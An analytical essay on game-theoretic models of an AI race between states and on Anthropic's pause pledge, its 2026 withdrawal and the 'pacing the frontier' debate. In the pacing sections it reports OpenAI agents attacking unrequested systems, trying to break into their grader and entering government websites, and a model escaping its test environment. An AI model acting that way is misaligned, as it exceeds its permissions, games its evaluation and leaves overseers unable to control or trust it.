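In a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states, both race if they rate the harm of a catastrophe below 1.6 on the model's scale, and both pause if they rate it above 8.9. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. When one state is well ahead and both rate the harm at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower sees its only chance to win. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". At a rating of 5, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. A clear lead can therefore make a moratorium more stable if both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

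A state that pauses in this model takes longer and makes its system completely safe, but it can still finish first. It beats a racing rival 18% of the time when the two are evenly matched, and the leader in the table does so 62% of the time when it pauses. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, racing would always be the better response to a racing rival in a winner-takes-all contest, however bad a catastrophe would be. The risk is 15% whether one state races or both do, so a second racer again adds no danger.

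The model therefore supports slow, careful development more strongly than a complete stop while a rival continues. The threshold of 1.6 for a moratorium that both states observe is easy to meet if a catastrophe could mean human extinction.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but none shows how a government would weigh a catastrophe against falling behind China. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

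### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, then change one payoff at a time. The payoff numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

| Argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophes more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
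| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Their reasons for expecting more catastrophes go beyond a loss of control. A rival might attack to stop a project, or someone might misuse a system that works exactly as intended. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, which helps little if competition prevents the developer from stopping when the system fails the test. If these arguments are right, the race is worse for both sides, but each would still gain by racing while the other holds back, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

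The change from 4 to 3 matters more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate others, and rivals could prevent that by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. If so, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. When they add the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and less risk of war, mutual restraint becomes the best outcome, which makes the game a stag hunt.

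Racing is still the best reply to a racing rival in all four rows, because it scores 1 or 2 and holding back scores 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination, which could push the value of mutual racing below 0. But a rival racing alone could also cause extinction, so the value of holding back alone would have to fall below 0 too. Which of the two values falls further depends on how much danger the second racer adds.

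Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions used to justify racing and conclude that the race is a stag hunt. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The developer can avoid an attack only if the rival does not notice the project or thinks it can win the race itself. An advantage that large would also require a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And a small group that could overpower foreign armies could probably overpower its own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

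This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive. It is weaker against people who only want to stay a few months ahead in ordinary AI, though they also have less reason to fear losing.

Katzke and Futerman add that even very imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement. But that assumes both governments see the same danger. In the worked example, a leader who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% instead of 15% would expect to gain 0.45 by racing while the rival held back. That leader faces a prisoner's dilemma even if the other side faces a stag hunt. Persuading both governments that the danger is real may therefore matter as much as inspecting their data centres.

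### War and shared safety research

Rendall and colleagues, who don't use a formal model, warned in October 2026 that a racing country could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of its own system. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments might each believe they could win a war.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack an AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. An attack would become more likely if AI systems were visibly improving themselves very fast. Payoff tables that include only winning, losing and loss of control omit the risk of an attack.

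Rendall and colleagues argue that the race has not yet begun. They cite the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The most practical proposal is for a country to research how to control advanced AI and share the results, even without an agreement. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the worked example, if shared research cut a lone rival's risk from 15% to 5%, our expected loss from staying out would fall from 2.35 to 1.45. The rival would have its own reasons to use the research, since no government wants to lose control of its AI. But sharing could also help a rival catch up, because an AI system that reliably follows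 instructions is more useful.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models include only two choices, but governments have many more. Suppose that P is 0.22 in the worked example, so racing yields −2.2 and staying out yields −2.35. Suppose also that racing more carefully would lower our chance of winning to 40% and the overall risk to 17%. This third option would yield about −1.87, which is better than either of the others. Roussel and colleagues suspect that such an option would sometimes be rational, but they have not modelled it.

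These models also assume only two states. If a pause depends on two rivals holding back, and each independently does so with probability 0.8, the chance that both do is only 0.64. So a pause may look reckless with two rivals even if it looks safe with one. A lagging country may also learn from the leader, for example through distillation. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage for the second mover would change their results, probably by making it less urgent to be first.

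The models treat a country as one person with one set of interests. A president facing an election in two years may fear blame for losing the AI race more than a catastrophe that might come after they leave office. A leader who expected to control the winning system might also value victory far more than voters would. Roussel and colleagues mention elections as a reason a government's short-term choices may conflict with its country's long-term interests.

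Nobody can measure the most important numbers, either. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after reviewing expert surveys. Typical forecasts of human extinction were around 5%, while an older survey gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. In the worked example, a state whose rival has stopped should race if the risk is 5% and hold back if it is 31%. The case for staying out of a race that a rival will run anyway depends on how much a second racer would add to the risk, and these papers report no survey that asked experts about this.

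## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the campaign to slow AI development

Anthropic has argued on both sides of this question. In September 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that a careful company that stops alone could make the world more dangerous. Nine months later it postponed training its next model, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow the whole industry.

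### The pledge and its escape clause

Anthropic's pledge to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

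The pledge always had an exception, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help to stop it. Anthropic widened the exception considerably in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. Anthropic could now weaken its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

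From then on, the pledge depended on what rivals did. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people still believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

The policy changed behaviour at Anthropic and elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed its engineers to build better filters, deployed in May 2025, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. Rivals therefore matched Anthropic's restraint at first, although publishing a framework costs a company much less than stopping work on a profitable model.

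### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

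This is the inaction argument with a careless competitor in the place of China. Anthropic added three practical reasons in its announcement:

- The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
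- The federal government had done little about AI safety and was giving priority to competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The third reason is a strange one for dropping a promise to pause, because the pledge would have mattered precisely when a safeguard was impossible. Ambiguous tests don't justify dropping it either, since Anthropic had been adding safeguards whenever it was unsure and could have continued to do so. The decision therefore rests mainly on the claim that a lone pause would do more harm than good. That might be true, but Anthropic did not estimate how much safety research a pause would prevent or how much more carelessly its competitors would behave if it paused.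 Anthropic also stood to lose a great deal of money by pausing.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic replaced the general pledge with narrower promises that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
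| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing about waiting |

For now, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured by the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

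The word "all" in the second row means that Anthropic is free to continue if four competitors have excellent safeguards and a fifth does not. It is also free to continue if the fifth is too secretive for anyone to assess its safeguards, since the promise requires strong evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Conditional promises like these can help in a stag hunt, because a competitor that reads the appendix knows that if it improves its own safeguards, Anthropic might have to wait. But the promises are weakest in a close race against a careless rival, which is when developers are most tempted to cut their own precautions, according to the race models.

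### Marginal risk as a justification

Anthropic also set rules for going ahead when it believes that AI as a whole is dangerous. It may argue that the marginal risk is low because its own models add little to a risk that other companies' models create anyway. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision.

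The argument can be correct for each company and still create danger when all of them act on it. Suppose three companies can each build a model that carries a 10% risk of disaster if at least one of them releases it, and further releases add no risk. Once two have decided to release it, the third adds no risk by doing the same. Each company can reason this way about the other two, so all three release the model, and the public faces a 10% risk that it would not face if all three refused.

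A company's marginal risk also looks smaller when its rivals are more reckless, so the excuse is easiest to use when the danger is greatest. A calculation that counts only the harm a model might do directly leaves out its effect on competitors, who may hurry to catch up. Anthropic's rules at least require the company to disclose that it is using this argument. Under the old policy, it could have kept the pledge and relied on the footnote without saying so.

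### GovAI's criticism and partial defence

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation. A real pause would also have been credible evidence that the company believed its own warnings, and might have moved governments to act. Publishing a report that defends a release despite unacceptable risk would not have the same effect.

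They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They argued that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work. They also objected that Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

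On closer study, they came to a more favourable view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they thought it was worse to keep a promise the company would not honour than to admit that it would not honour it. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place, and its new reports cover some unreleased models that it uses internally.

 

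### The call to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over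 much of the internet.

He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as banks sometimes do with regulators, so the evaluators could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic committed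 to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two depend on rivals.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei still makes the inaction argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to slow down by less than its lead, and to make that lead last longer by restricting China's access to chips.

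Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead and work at three-quarters speed for a year while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead would shrink to five months, or to two if the American companies worked at half speed. If Chinese companies depend partly on copying American models, they will slow down too, and the lead will shrink less.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but China is only months behind. The plan therefore needs either a Chinese slowdown or the much longer lead that Anthropic expects from tighter export controls.

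*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply to worries about China. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the danger from China against the danger of unsafe AI, and is far enough ahead that it can take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as part of the effort to restrain China.

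He asks Washington to do much more at home. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and submit to outside tests and resident evaluators. The government could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. If a model was much better than its predecessors, companies would not be allowed to use it to improve future ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

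Amodei wants Beijing to cooperate on safety under terms that outsiders can check. He welcomed White House steps towards a hotline through which the two governments could report AI incidents to each other. But Chinese leaders have reason to distrust a wider agreement, because his plan would also deny China chips and aims to keep it from building powerful AI first. Export controls may protect the American lead but make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

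Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that the lead is long enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower work, and that only a deal with China could provide that time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. His proposal is still conditional restraint, but the United States would pause first and accept some risk in the hope of an agreement.

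### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic announced limits of its own on 30 November. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

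No accident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei said the delay had let the company move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The difference is consistent with Anthropic's February policy of making modest promises alone and asking the whole industry for stronger ones.

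Lifland's group has modelled how much the waiting periods would delay two milestones if developers applied them to every improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. By the same model's estimate, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A developer could also weaken a waiting period by improving its models in small steps, none large enough to count as a new frontier.

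Others were less patient, including Häggström (2026), who in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h and now thinks 85 is closer, while he wants to stop the car entirely.

The wait might matter more if it gets longer. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to Anthropic's threshold for calling a model "highly capable", although the two measures may use different baselines. Beyond that threshold, the company would have to decide whether its lead was large enough that it owed the public a delay.

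### Three objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

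The objection about small models is weak as long as the law covers only frontier models, as Amodei proposes, though a badly drafted law could cover more. Sacks has a stronger point about new competitors at the frontier, which would have to pay for audits and evaluators before they had much income. But a waiting period most hurts the company with the best model, which has the most to gain from using it in research.

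Sacks had already dismissed the alarm in September. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure drew attention to the issue. Even if he were right about the motives, the risks and the remedies would still need to be addressed.

A second group of critics fears that slowing down would benefit China. The American Enterprise Institute made this objection to a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence. It applies less strongly to pacing, because a leader that slows down still makes progress. The objection is strongest if export controls fail, or if a small lead in self-improving AI quickly becomes a large one, in which case even a few months could matter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia,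 have disagreed about China and open models all year. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them.

Other critics accept the danger but don't want AI companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei partly concedes the point by asking for laws that would bind his own company. The government would then have the power to block a model. Lifland also prefers this arrangement, though he expects fierce disputes over how dangerous each model is.

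### What rivals did

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the September essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed its general direction. At the White House on 29 September, leading companies signed a voluntary accord that supported outside evaluators. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new stage.

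The table lists what companies did, as opposed to what they supported.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Action | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | An unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites |
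| 28 September | OpenAI | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of its safety standard |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed pre-training and adopted a 14-day wait | Precaution, by its own account |
| November | Moonshot | Published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Planned release |

OpenAI's pauses were the most substantial restraint of the year, but they were not a response to Anthropic's example. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first on 18 August, almost four weeks before Amodei's essay. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) linked the second to the company's disclosures about its agents. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. If anything, OpenAI influenced Anthropic, since Amodei cited an OpenAI accident as a reason to slow down.

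Anthropic did not announce a training delay of its own until 30 November, two months after OpenAI's second pause. VandeHei and Allen list statements of support from Google DeepMind and Microsoft that week, but no comparable delays. They also found that Washington had passed no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

Amodei believes good practices spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This may explain why rivals copied Anthropic's framework after 2023. Mowshowitz replies that a company that stays at the front to set an example also draws its rivals into a faster race, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

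Rivals have therefore matched the easier forms of restraint, such as written policies, but have mostly supported the harder ones only in words. Nobody has clearly exploited such restraint yet. Moonshot kept releasing models, but it would probably have done so anyway, and a delay that sets Anthropic back a few days gives competitors little advantage. Investors did not immediately penalize the company either. Its shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons.

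No leading company has paused alone for long enough to test Anthropic's February warning that a lone pause could make the world less safe. OpenAI's pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop training after a frightening accident, even if no other company has promised to do the same. In January Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to resume training, and a long extension of its pause would test its warning much better than six weeks would.
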